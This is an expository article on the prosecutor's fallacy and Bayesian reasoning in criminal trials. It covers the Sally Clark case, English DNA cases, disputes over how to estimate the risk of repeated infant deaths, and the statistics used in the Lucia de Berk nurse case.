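The swap is hard to notice in ordinary English. Under cross-examination, Meadow gave 1 in 73 million as "the chance of the children dying naturally in these circumstances". His words could mean the chance that two newborn brothers will both die naturally, or the chance that two brothers already dead died naturally. The judges at the first appeal did not think Meadow had misused the figure, but said he had not helped to explain how little it meant. The Court of Appeal went further in 2003, saying that putting 1 in 73 million and "once in a century" before the jury was "tantamount to saying" that one could be just about sure of murder without considering the other evidence.

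### Where the name comes from

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named the prosecutor's fallacy after a deputy district attorney who had told one of them that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of a matching trait. If the defendant and the criminal share a blood type found in 10% of people, the attorney reasoned, there is a 90% chance that the defendant is guilty.

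Thompson and Schumann replied with an example. Suppose all lawyers own a briefcase, and so does one person in ten overall. By the attorney's logic, a man with a briefcase has a 90% chance of being a lawyer. But if 5 in every 1,000 people are lawyers, only 5 of the 100 briefcase owners among them are lawyers, so the chance is 5%.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers have used the prosecutor's fallacy too, to argue for innocence. Thompson and Schumann also described an opposite mistake, which they had first heard from a defence lawyer and called the defense attorney's fallacy. If 1% of people have the criminal's blood type, 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. The lawyer concludes that the defendant's match is irrelevant, but overlooks that hardly any of those 10,000 people are suspects.

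To find out how readily people make these mistakes, they asked 144 students to judge a robbery in which a hair from the robber's ski mask matched the suspect's. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. The information was the same, but 22% of the first group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 4% of the second.

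Most students, however, gave the hair too little weight. Based on their opinions before they read about it, their estimates of the probability of guilt should have averaged 93%, but they averaged 63%. In a second experiment, with 73 students and a matching blood type, only 3% of the answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, and 56% gave the match no weight. Both experiments tested students who read a few pages rather than jurors who had sat through a trial, and neither used a number anywhere near as small as 1 in 73 million. The results make it plausible that some of Clark's jurors misread the figure, but they are not evidence that most did.

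### The English DNA cases

English judges first dealt with the fallacy in cases involving DNA evidence. When a suspect's DNA profile matches a stain from the crime scene, a forensic scientist usually states a match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen, unrelated person would also match.

At Andrew Deen's trial for rape, the match probability was 1 in 3 million. Balding (1997) explains in *Probable cause?* that the prosecution's witnesses confused this with a 1 in 3 million chance that Deen was innocent. In a country of nearly 60 million people, we would expect about 20 to match. According to the Open University, the judge repeated the mistake in his summing-up. In December 1993, the Court of Appeal held in *Regina v Deen* that the statistical evidence had been wrong in principle, and it quashed the conviction. The Independent credited this partly to the work of the statistician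 Peter Donnelly. A second jury convicted Deen without the error, so a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion.

In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), the same court suggested that judges instead tell the jury that perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that the jurors must decide on all the evidence whether he or one of the others left it. This wording gives a number of people instead of a probability, the same change that sharply reduced the error among the Californian students. Lord Justice Phillips also warned against the defence lawyer's version of the mistake. If only 26 men in the country match, he said, the match means little against a man with a convincing alibi at the other end of England, but if the man was near the scene, it would seem "almost incredible" that another of the 26 had been there too.

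The purpose of that judgment, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Bates* (2006), was to "expose and eradicate" the fallacy. It survived all the same. In 2003 the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Jamaica, found that a Jamaican trial judge had committed it. Newspapers did so too when scientists reopened the case of James Hanratty, whom the British state had hanged for murder in 1962. The scientists found a DNA profile on old exhibits that about 1 person in 2.5 million would share, and Dawid quotes a press report that there was therefore a 1 in 2.5 million chance that Hanratty was not the killer. At that point nobody had a sample of Hanratty's DNA to compare it with. (They exhumed the body in 2001, and it matched.)

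Clark's lawyers cited *Deen* at the first appeal, and Dawid and Ian Evett, a statistical expert at the Forensic Science Service, were ready to explain the fallacy in person. Lord Justice Henry declined to hear them because, he said, "it's hardly rocket science". But James (2002), in *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*, quotes a paper in which the mathematician Ray Hill says of the argument for Clark's guilt, "The logic almost convinces me, and I know about the prosecutor's fallacy!"

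### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule can be used to calculate P(innocent | evidence) from P(evidence | innocent), but it requires more information. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on guilt mean that guilt is three times as probable as innocence, so the probability of guilt is 3/4.

Write G for guilty, I for innocent and E for the evidence. The chance that somebody is guilty and that the evidence also turns up is P(G) × P(E|G). It is also P(E) × P(G|E), since it doesn't matter which you consider first. The same goes for innocence. Setting the two expressions equal in each case, and then dividing the equation for guilt by the one for innocence, makes P(E) cancel out:

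P(G|E) / P(I|E) = P(G) / P(I) × P(E|G) / P(E|I)

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

- The prior odds are how much more probable guilt is than innocence before you count this piece of evidence.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 favours innocence.
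- The posterior odds are the odds after you have counted the evidence. They become the prior odds for the next piece.

P(evidence | innocent) is only one of the four numbers on the right-hand side. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy ignores the other three. Their answer is roughly right if a guilty person would be certain to produce the evidence and if guilt and innocence were equally probable beforehand, but equal probability is a strange assumption to make about a defendant one knows nothing about.

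Dawid works through a real example, the trial of Denis Adams for a sexual assault in the mid-1990s (he was not the Adams of the Doheny case). Adams's DNA matched, and the prosecution had no other evidence against him. The victim did not pick him out at an identification parade and said he didn't look like her attacker. His girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued it might be as high as 1 in 2 million.

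Dawid starts from the defence's figure of about 200,000 men who could have committed the crime. The probabilities for the other evidence are guesses that Donnelly, the defence's expert, offered the jurors as examples. He supposed that the victim would fail to identify Adams 10% of the time if Adams was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, and that the girlfriend would give him an alibi 25% of the time if he was guilty and 50% if he was innocent.

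| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Odds on guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 199,999 | 0.0005% |
| DNA match | 2,000,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Victim did not identify him | 1/9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Alibi | 1/2 | 5 to 9 | 36% |

The prosecutor's fallacy would have made Adams's guilt seem almost certain. With the prosecution's match probability, the final probability of guilt is 98%, so the size of a tiny match probability matters, even when both candidate values make a chance match look practically impossible.

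Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that each item is independent of the others once you know whether the defendant is guilty. Balding warns that the ratio for one item may depend on those already counted. For example, if both the victim and an onlooker failed to recognise a suspect because the street was dark, their evidence would count for less than if they had failed independently. So someone using Bayes's rule can still wrongly assume independence.

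The jury convicted Adams, and so did the jury at his retrial, where jurors were given calculators and a form for their own probabilities. The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal, saying that jurors evaluate evidence "not by means of a formula, mathematical or otherwise". The judges' concern is understandable, because nobody knows reliably how often a guilty man's girlfriend will give him a false alibi. But they objected to teaching Bayes' rule to juries, and that objection doesn't affect the validity of the rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability.

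### Forty families

Dawid analysed the Clark case by counting families instead of using formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks is 1 in 5 million and the chance of two murders is 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million such families, about 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and about 10 would lose two to murder.

At this stage, the jurors know only that the Clarks are one of the 40 families who have lost two babies. In 30 of the 40, the cause was SIDS. If SIDS and murder are the only possible causes, the probability of SIDS is 3 in 4 and that of murder is 1 in 4. The other 149,999,960 families made the original probabilities so small, but they no longer enter the calculation because they did not lose two babies.

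The medical evidence then changes the odds on murder through a likelihood ratio. In Dawid's example, the signs that the pathologists found would appear in 1 in 20 double murders and 1 in 100 double SIDS cases. They are unusual in both, but five times as probable after murder, so the odds on murder rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of about 63%. Evidence that a baby had an infection or a dangerous gene would lower the odds.

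Dawid also applied Meadow's method to murder. England and Wales had 649,489 live births in 1996, and officials classed 14 of those babies as murdered in their first year, which is about 1 in 46,000. Squaring that gives prior odds of about 1 in 2 billion for two murders in one family. Two deaths are certain if the mother murdered both babies, and have a 1 in 73 million chance if SIDS is the only other possible cause, so the likelihood ratio is 73 million. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.0365 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 3.5%. The prosecutor's fallacy treats the same 1 in 73 million as the probability of innocence, which puts the probability of guilt above 99.99999%.

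Dawid calls the murder figure at least as spurious as Meadow's and uses it only to show the form of the argument. The 3.5% is unreliable because it rests on squaring a murder rate, which assumes that a parent who has killed one baby is no more likely than anyone else to kill another. People dispute how wrong this assumption is. The calculation also compares a SIDS rate for low-risk families with a murder rate for all families.

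The calculation also considers only two explanations, that both babies died of SIDS or that both were murdered. By the same crude method, the chance that one died of SIDS and the other was murdered is about 1 in 200 million, roughly eleven times the chance of a double murder. Including this possibility raises the probability that somebody murdered at least one of the babies from 3.5% to about 29%. The new figure is no more reliable than the old one, but the jump shows how much the result depends on which explanations are included. The judges in 2003 also noted that the jury had to return a separate verdict on each boy, while the 1 in 73 million figure encouraged jurors to consider the deaths together. If either death was not SIDS, the judges said, that figure was "wholly irrelevant".

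### Two separate errors

Assuming independence produces a wrong number, while the prosecutor's fallacy misinterprets a number, and people can make either mistake without the other. For the table below, we need a probability of two cot deaths that was not calculated by squaring the probability of one. James reports an estimate by Hill, who counted five double cot deaths among the CESDI study's 470,000 births and, after adjusting for parents who had declined to be interviewed, arrived at about 1 in 84,000. This is probably too high, like Hill's other early estimates, but it will do as an example.

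| | Fallacy committed: the figure is read as the chance of innocence | Fallacy avoided: the figure is compared with the chance of murder |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence assumed** | 1 in 73 million, so guilt is practically certain | 1 in 73 million against 1 in 2 billion, so guilt is about 3.5% probable |
| **Independence not assumed** | 1 in 84,000, so guilt is 99.999% certain | 1 in 84,000 against an estimate for two murders that also avoids squaring |

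Much of the public made both errors. The Lawyer's *The numbers game* describes the popular view that at odds of 1 in 73 million "there was no other explanation". Dawid interprets the numbers correctly, but his calculation starts from flawed ones.

The bottom left-hand cell is the easiest to overlook. Many of Clark's supporters concentrated on replacing 1 in 73 million with a larger, less incriminating probability. But correcting the multiplication would have helped Clark little with a reader who mistakes the number for the chance of innocence, because that reader would still convict at 1 in 84,000, or even at the 1 in 8,543 for a single death. The same mistake occurs in DNA cases, where geneticists have good grounds for multiplying the frequencies of different markers but lawyers and experts still misread the result.

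Only the bottom right-hand cell avoids both errors, but it contains no answer because calculating one would require a reliable estimate of how often parents murder two babies.

### When a tiny probability counts

Many people will still find an accident with a probability of 1 in 73 million hard to believe, even if they accept that this figure isn't the chance of innocence.

Dawid answers that if rarity ruled out accident, it would also rule out murder, since two murders in one family are also extremely rare. It would even rule out the deaths of Christopher and Harry Clark, since two infant deaths in one family are rare whatever the cause. Once something improbable has certainly happened, every explanation of it, including the true one, will probably look improbable.

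A small probability counts against an explanation only when a rival explanation makes the event more probable. The chance of being dealt all thirteen spades from a fair shuffle is about 1 in 635 billion, but so is the chance of any other particular hand. The spades look suspicious because a cheat might well deal them on purpose, whereas no cheat would bother to arrange a particular ordinary hand.

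The objection is partly right, because murder does make the deaths of two babies more probable. On Meadow's figure, the deaths multiplied the odds on a double murder by 73 million. If the probability of two cot deaths were 1 in a trillion, and that of two murders still 1 in 2 billion, two murders would be 500 times as probable as two cot deaths. The judges at the first appeal went too far when they dismissed the figure as merely a distraction, because an accurate figure could have been usefully compared with the probability of two murders. The Royal Statistical Society was more careful when it told the Lord Chancellor that the rarity of two SIDS deaths was "taken alone, of little value".

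The rarity of an accident does not make murder the more likely explanation if murder is rarer still. In a DNA case, the police often have another reason to suspect the defendant, such as his presence near the scene, and then even a modest match probability can be enough to convict him. Apart from the disputed post-mortem findings, the case against Sally Clark depended on how often a mother murders two babies, which nobody at her trial asked.

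## Does a second death make murder the better explanation?

Dawid made a deliberately crude estimate of the chance of two murders in one family by squaring the rate for one, as Meadow had done with cot deaths. Sesardic, the philosopher who defended Meadow's squaring, thought the parallel was false. If a mother kills a baby and doctors put the death down to natural causes, she will still be looking after her next baby, who is in far more danger than most.

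Two deaths in a family can be correlated because the children share a gene or live in the same smoky house, or because a parent is killing them. Sesardic calculated that, if one accepted the statisticians' premises and corrected their mistakes, the probability that Clark had murdered both her sons was over 99%. He said he was judging the statisticians' reasoning and took no position on whether she was guilty.

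### Three ratios

Sesardic considered only two explanations, two SIDS deaths (2S) and two murders (2M). He wrote Bayes's rule as a product of three ratios, with E standing for the evidence in the particular case:

posterior odds on 2S against 2M = P(S)/P(M) × P(second S | first S)/P(second M | first M) × P(E|2S)/P(E|2M)

The first ratio is how many times more common one SIDS death is than one murder. The second compares the risk of another SIDS death after a first with the risk of another murder after a first. The third is a likelihood ratio for the medical and other evidence. A result above 1 favours SIDS.

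For the first ratio, Sesardic used the CESDI study's overall SIDS rate of about 1 in 1,300. Each year, police in England and Wales recorded an average of 30 killings of babies under one, or about 1 in 21,400 births, so SIDS appears to be 16.4 times as common as murder. Dawid had calculated a much wider gap in a 2002 book chapter because he counted only seven killings in 1997. Sesardic found another 17 deaths in the official table that the authorities had not yet classified as accident or homicide. The statistics office advised including such cases when estimating homicides.

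The ratio of 16.4 depends on the assumption that every death recorded as SIDS really was one. Sesardic thought this unrealistic, since a parent can smother a baby with a soft object and leave nothing for a pathologist to find. He supposed that 10% of recorded SIDS deaths were covert homicides. Counting these deaths as murders hardly changes the SIDS rate, but it more than doubles the murder rate because so few murders were recorded. The ratio then falls to 5.6. It would be 8.6 if 5% were covert homicides and 3.1 if 20% were.

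For the second ratio, he put the risk of a second SIDS death at either 0.00069, the same as the corrected risk of a first, or four times that, the largest increase he found believable. The risk of a second murder is much harder to estimate because, as Joyce explained, there are almost no figures on double murders. Child murder is rare, and people known to have killed once are seldom free to kill again. She assumed that double murder is a tenth as common as single murder, which makes the risk of a second murder 0.1, and said this was almost certainly an overestimate. The mathematician Ray Hill had estimated 0.0078, or about 1 in 128.

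Sesardic adopted Joyce's figure and rejected Hill's. He complained that Hill had relied on a study of volunteer families and had taken the recorded numbers of single and double SIDS deaths at face value. He also found it hard to believe that a baby living with someone who had already killed a baby would face a less than 1% risk of being killed.

These inputs give the following odds before anybody considers the medical evidence. All four rows use 5.6 for the first ratio.

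| Risk of a second SIDS death | Risk of a second murder | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00069 (independence) | 0.1 (Joyce) | 26 to 1 for murder |
| 0.00276 (four times higher) | 0.1 (Joyce) | 6.5 to 1 for murder |
| 0.00069 (independence) | 0.0078 (Hill) | 2 to 1 for murder |
| 0.00276 (four times higher) | 0.0078 (Hill) | 2 to 1 for SIDS |

The first row is Sesardic's main result, which he rounded to 25 to 1. He also considered the assumptions in the second row. The last two rows come from putting Hill's figure for murder into Sesardic's formula, which Sesardic did not do himself.

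For the third ratio, Sesardic used Dawid's suggestion that the medical evidence was five times as probable after two murders as after two SIDS deaths. This raises the odds of murder from 25 to 1 to 125 to 1, which gives the 99% figure. It also raises the odds in the last row of the table to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%, which is too low to justify a conviction.

Joyce had left this ratio at 1 by treating the deaths as the only evidence. Sesardic was right to object, since the trial was mostly about injuries. But the factor of five isn't a measurement either. In his statement for the appeal, Dawid called his illustrative figures "entirely artificial" and asked that nobody treat them as part of his evidence. Sesardic also left out Harry's laboratory results, because he took the medical evidence from the judgment in the failed appeal of 2000. He used that judgment because the statisticians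 had intervened on the basis of what was known at that stage.

### The number that decides the answer

Hill, in *Multiple sudden infant deaths*, his 2004 paper, put the odds at between 4.5 to 1 and 9 to 1 in favour of two SIDS deaths over two murders. All his inputs were kinder to the parents than Sesardic's. He started from a ratio of about 17 for single deaths, with no allowance for covert homicides, raised the risk of a second SIDS death 5 to 10 times, and put the risk of a second murder below 1%. (Multiplying those inputs together gives even higher odds for SIDS than he published, roughly 8 to 1 up to 16 to 1.)

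Joyce's calculation also favoured SIDS. She put the chance of two cot deaths at 1 in 100,000 and of two murders at about 1 in 217,000, which made the probability of innocence a little over two-thirds. Her estimate for two cot deaths before rounding was 1 in 130,000, which gives 63%. She presented the result as a rough demonstration of reasonable doubt, not as an estimate of whether Clark was innocent.

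Joyce then wrote that the only way to disagree was to suppose that hundreds or thousands of mothers get away with murdering their children every year, but her own figures don't support this. If double murder is a tenth as common as single murder, the two explanations become equally probable at about 65 infant murders a year. She had counted 30, so 35 undetected murders a year would be enough.

Sesardic's result is just as easy to overturn. With his ratio of 5.6 and independent SIDS deaths, the two explanations are equally probable if the risk of a second murder is about 1 in 260. If a first SIDS death makes a second four times as likely, this threshold rises to about 1 in 65. Murder is the better explanation only above the threshold. Hill's 1 in 128 lies between the two thresholds, and Joyce's 1 in 10 is well above both.

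Many people would guess that a baby left with an undetected killer faces a risk greater than 1 in 65. That intuition is the strongest part of Sesardic's argument, but it is only an intuition. He also treated one of Joyce's numbers as a best estimate, though Joyce had chosen it because it was generous to the prosecution.

The true value is unknown, because murders mistaken for natural deaths aren't counted as murders. Researchers can study only the killers who were found out. Levene and Bacon reviewed the main studies of this kind in *Sudden unexpected death and covert homicide in infancy*. Meadow had described 81 deaths that doctors first thought natural and courts later attributed to a parent. Nearly half of the roughly 50 families had lost more than one child. In another study, the paediatrician David Southall and colleagues used hidden cameras in hospitals to catch parents suffocating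 their children. The children in that study had 41 older siblings, 12 of whom had died, and the researchers concluded that abuse had caused nine of those deaths.

Those numbers suggest a risk far above 1 in 65, but neither study can measure that risk. A second death is one of the main reasons anyone investigates a first, so parents who killed twice are much more likely to end up in such a study than parents who killed once. Meadow's cases were also referrals to a famous specialist over 18 years, during which England and Wales had more than 20,000 SIDS deaths.

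### How many SIDS deaths are murders?

The 10% that Sesardic used for covert homicides comes from Levene and Bacon. Expert panels in the CESDI study had reviewed the file on each death and judged maltreatment to be the main cause in 6.4% of the SIDS cases and a secondary or alternative cause in another 8.1%. Levene and Bacon counted all of the first group and half of the second as homicides, which makes about 10%, or 34 deaths a year in England and Wales. They called this a crude assumption. The panels' definition of maltreatment included negligence and poor care, so some of these babies may have died without anyone meaning to kill them.

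Other estimates vary. John Emery, the pathologist who did most to persuade doctors that some cot deaths were killings, suggested 10% to 20%. In Leeds, researchers found serious abuse or neglect behind 10 of 37 unexpected deaths, while a study of 69 families in a more rural part of the same county attributed only four deaths to maltreatment, two in each of two families. The 10% is a reasonable middle value, and changing it affects Sesardic's answer less than changing the risk of a second murder. Even assuming no covert homicides, his formula gives odds of about 8 to 1 for murder if we use Joyce's 0.1 and treat SIDS deaths as independent.

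Levene and Bacon also rejected the assumption of independence behind Sesardic's main result.

### Were the Clarks like the families in the statistics?

Dawid took his SIDS rate from low-risk families but his murder rate from all families. Sesardic avoided this mismatch by using the general population for both, because he couldn't find a reliable murder rate for prosperous, non-smoking families with older mothers. His figures therefore describe an average family rather than one like the Clarks.

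Correcting this could help either side. In a family like theirs, the risk of a first SIDS death is much lower than average, and if deaths are independent, so is the risk of a second. If affluence lowers the risk of a first murder by the same proportion but doesn't make a parent who has already killed less likely to kill again, Sesardic's 26 to 1 becomes about 170 to 1. But murder may be even rarer in such families than this assumes. Joyce pointed out that in most infant killings the children had been poorly cared for, the family was poor, one parent was absent and social services already had a file.

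But the killings Joyce described were all recognised by the authorities, and they may be a poor guide to the others. According to Levene and Bacon, recognised killings often involve obvious violence and the killer is usually a man, whereas mothers commit most covert killings. So nobody knows how much less likely than average a mother like Clark was to smother a baby.

### Counting what happened to real families

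Another approach is to skip the three ratios and investigate why particular families lost more than one baby, as Carpenter and colleagues did with the CONI families. Of 46 second deaths, they judged 40 natural and 6 probable homicides. They also identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double homicides, a ratio of 9 to 1. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 80.

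This is close to Hill's answer and very far from Sesardic's, but it depends on the disputed classification described earlier. If the percentages from Bacon's review apply to all 40 supposedly natural deaths, and every undetermined death was natural, natural deaths outnumber homicides by about 3 to 1. If every undetermined death was instead a homicide, homicides outnumber natural deaths by about 1.7 to 1.

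Levene and Bacon cite three other sets of investigated cases. The Folbigg Inquiry adds some details about the first two, and Contemporary Pediatrics' *Examining recurrent SUDI in families* summarises the later CONI records.

| Cases | Homicide | SIDS or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Emery, 12 families with repeated cot deaths | 5 | 2 |
| Wolkind and colleagues, 57 deaths in 27 families | 31 | 5 |
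| CONI, 33 deaths among the first 5,000 babies | 7, and 3 more suspected | 8 |
| CONI, 29 deaths from 2000 to 2015 | 4 | 15 |

Homicide makes up between 14% and 55% of these cases. Among single deaths registered as SIDS, it is usually estimated at about 10%. So Sesardic is probably right that a second death makes murder more likely than it was after the first, but none of these studies comes near the 96% that his odds of 26 to 1 imply. He could reply that parents who kill are good at hiding it and that the investigators missed many of them. Levene and Bacon also thought that the CONI figure might be too low because families chose whether to join. It would still take a very large number of missed murders to raise the share to 96%.

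The table also shows how much the odds of homicide depend on leaving out other natural causes. In the study by Wolkind and colleagues, homicides outnumber SIDS deaths by 6 to 1. But 21 of the 57 deaths were neither, and counting those as innocent lowers the odds of homicide to about 1.2 to 1. Sesardic considered only SIDS and murder because the statisticians had done so. Levene and Bacon list several inherited conditions that can kill more than one child in a family while remaining undiagnosed, including faults in the way the body burns fat, heart rhythm disorders and a congenital narrowing of the airway.

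Leaving these out affects the third ratio as well as the other two. Because SIDS deaths are unexplained by definition, almost any abnormality found at the post-mortem will look more probable after murder than after SIDS. But the same abnormality may be quite probable after an infection, a difficult birth or an attempt at resuscitation. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions because of new evidence that Harry might have died of a natural illness.

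Comparing two SIDS deaths only with two murders also leaves out cases with one of each, though this omission matters less. *Sally Clark Revisited* (2014), a post on a blog about probability, points out that the prosecution needed to prove only one murder, so two SIDS deaths should be compared with at least one murder. On one statistician's assumptions, this correction reduces the odds for the defence from 30 to 1 to about 5 to 2, but the effect is this large only because squaring had made double murder implausibly rare. In the last row of Sesardic's table, where a second murder has a risk of 0.0078, adding the mixed cases changes the odds for SIDS only from 2 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1.

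### Waneta Hoyt and Maxine Robinson

Doctors and courts can also do harm by refusing to draw any conclusion from repeated deaths. Sesardic's main example is Waneta Hoyt, a mother in New York State who had already lost three young children when the paediatrician Alfred Steinschneider began to study her family. Steinschneider suspected that an inherited fault made the babies stop breathing. He put her next two babies, Molly and Noah, on breathing monitors in hospital. Each died at about two months old, the day after going home.

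Steinschneider published the two cases in 1972 as SIDS, and many researchers took the paper as strong evidence that SIDS runs in families. His theory dominated the field for twenty years and led to widespread home monitoring. In 1986 a forensic pathologist from Texas told a New York prosecutor that she thought the babies in the paper had been murdered. Investigators identified the family from the initials in the paper and the death records. Hoyt confessed to killing all five children, saying she couldn't bear their crying. She later withdrew the confession, but a jury convicted her in 1995 and she died in prison.

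The Hoyt case also shows how one mistake can distort both terms of Sesardic's second ratio. For more than twenty years, researchers could count those murders as repeated SIDS deaths, which would make SIDS seem more likely to recur and murder less likely to.

Maxine Robinson's nine-month-old daughter Victoria died in County Durham, England, in 1989, and the authorities accepted it as a cot death. Her other two children, Christine and Anthony, died in 1993. Robinson said that these were cot deaths too, and some of the experts at her trial agreed, but Meadow gave evidence against her, and in 1995 a jury convicted her of murdering them. After the Clark appeal, the Attorney General ordered a review of many such convictions. Before anyone could review hers, Robinson told a fellow prisoner that she had smothered all three children, and in 2004 she pleaded guilty to murdering Victoria.

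If someone had recognised the first killing in either family, the later children might have lived. Neither case helps to estimate how often this happens, because both are famous because the killings were discovered. They do show that repeated deaths should sometimes arouse suspicion. Levene and Bacon advised that a previous unexplained death should always raise serious concern and lead to a thorough search for inherited disease, since natural causes can also recur.

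### Chance, a shared cause and intent

The dispute between Sesardic and the statisticians is easier to follow with three explanations instead of two. The deaths may be independent bad luck. They may have an innocent shared cause, such as a gene or a dangerous way of putting babies to bed. Or somebody may have intended them. The last two explanations involve a persistent cause, one that is still there when the next baby arrives.

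In a hypothetical example, a million families have three babies each. Ten families carry a gene that gives each baby a 1 in 4 chance of dying. Ten others have a parent who kills each baby with the same probability and leaves no trace. In the rest, each baby has an independent 1 in 1,300 risk of dying.

| Babies lost | Families, by chance | Families with the gene | Families with a killer |
|---|---|---|---|
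| The first | 769 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The first two | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

After one death, bad luck is the explanation in more than 99% of the families. After two it is the explanation in about a third, and after three in practically none. Repeated deaths are therefore strong evidence against independent chance. But the gene and the killer are as probable as each other, however many deaths there are.

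Repetition favours murder over an innocent shared cause only if murder is more likely to recur. If the parents in the example killed half their babies instead of a quarter, each further death would double the odds of murder relative to the gene. If they killed fewer than a quarter, each further death would lower those odds. Sesardic's second ratio is meant to make this comparison, but his figure for repeated SIDS is an average over all bereaved families, most of whom were just unlucky. It is a poor guide to the risk in a family with a dangerous gene, where the next baby's chance of dying can be as high as any rate one might assume for a murderer.

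The same excess of double deaths can therefore support opposite conclusions, and the count alone can't settle which is right. According to James, Hill counted five double cot deaths in the CESDI study, whereas independence would predict about 0.3. Hill took the excess as a sign that some families are prone to SIDS. Someone who shared Sesardic's suspicions could take it as a sign that some parents had killed twice.

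Experts in the Folbigg case also inferred a persistent cause from the repeated deaths. Dr Susan Beal, whose study of recurrence came up earlier, told the prosecution that in every family she knew with more than three sudden deaths, doctors had at first attributed several of the deaths to SIDS and later found another diagnosis. She thought repeated deaths had two relatively common causes: parents who left babies lying face down and unobserved, and parents who killed them. At the second inquiry, according to Cosmos' *Meadow's Law and bad statistics*, Dr Calum MacRae found it hard to believe that one cause had killed the two girls and a separate one the two boys. He accepted that this was the same reasoning as Meadow's law, but it led him to suggest that all four children shared an unidentified gene or some other cause, rather than that they were murdered.

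Two families in the study by Carpenter and colleagues each lost one baby before joining the CONI programme and two more while they were in it. According to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*, the researchers concluded that all three deaths in one family were SIDS and that a parent had killed all three children in the other.

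## How does the way incidents are found and counted distort the inference?

Nobody disputed how many babies had died in the Clark and Folbigg families. On a hospital ward, however, some patients are bound to die, so somebody has to decide which deaths and emergencies are suspicious enough to count. That person often decides after a colleague has come under suspicion, and the count can then look damning even if the colleague has done nothing wrong.

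The best-studied example is the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk's case. In 2001 a child in her care died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, after months of staff gossip about her troubled childhood and striking personality. Hospital officials went back through her shifts and picked out eight more deaths or resuscitations as suspicious, and investigators then found others at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked before. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the total to seven murders and three attempts. After her case was reopened, judges acquitted her of all charges in 2010.

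### Fourteen incidents in 201 shifts

An incident, for the purposes of the trial, was roughly any occasion when a patient needed resuscitation, successful or not. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the figures that the court's expert used:

| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
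| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

She worked 12% of the shifts and was present at 52% of the incidents.

The expert was Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who had studied mathematics. He assumed that every shift had the same probability of an incident, whoever was on duty and whatever the time of day, and that incidents happened independently of one another. On those assumptions, the calculation is like shuffling 1,734 cards, one for each shift, with de Berk's 201 coloured red, and dealing 27, one for each incident. On average about three will be red, and the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 3.8 million.

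Elffers calculated a separate probability for each ward instead of pooling them like this. The table gives about 1 in 9 million for the Juliana, 1 in 73 for ward 41 and 1 in 14 for ward 42. He multiplied the Juliana result by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because any of them might have had the run of bad luck, which made it about 1 in 335,000. Then he multiplied the three results together and got 1 in 342 million.

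Each of the three is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying p-values doesn't give another p-value. A nurse with an ordinary record has a p-value of about 1/2 on any ward, since about half of innocent nurses would do at least as badly. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, imagine such a nurse working on 100 wards. After only 20 wards, the product of her p-values is already about 1 in a million, so multiplying them would make her look like a murderer just because she had worked on many wards.

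The product is the chance of doing as badly as de Berk on all three wards at once. But a nurse with fewer incidents on one ward and more on another would have looked just as suspicious, and a proper p-value has to include those combinations too. A textbook correction by the statistician Ronald Fisher does this. Applied to Elffers's three results, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, put it at 1 in 1,000, which doesn't follow from those results.)

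The most notorious mistake in the case made the number about 200 times too small, but the corrected number would still alarm most people. The assumption that all nurses have the same risk had a much larger effect.

### Letting nurses differ

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong kept Elffers's data but gave each nurse her own incident rate. There were 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, so a nurse with an average rate would have about 3.13 in 201 shifts. They assumed that nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution around that average, which means that low rates are common and high ones become steadily rarer. Given her rate, a nurse's incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. Averaging over all the possible rates gives a simple formula, where m is the average number of incidents:

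P(k or more incidents) = (m / (1 + m))^k

For 14 incidents this is (3.13/4.13)^14, or about 1 in 49.

In this model, however many incidents a nurse has had, she has about a 76% chance (3.13/4.13) of having at least one more, because each incident is evidence that her rate is high. If every nurse had the same rate, a nurse with 14 incidents would have about a 21% chance of having another.

The spread of the counts shows the same thing. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, here 3.13. When rates differ, the variance of the rates adds to this:

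variance of the count = average count + variance of the nurses' expected counts

Differences in the underlying rates therefore always make the variance exceed the mean, just as hidden risk groups produce extra double deaths among families. If the rates are exponentially distributed, these differences add m², or 9.8, to the variance, for a total of 12.9. A count of 14 is then three standard deviations above the average instead of six.

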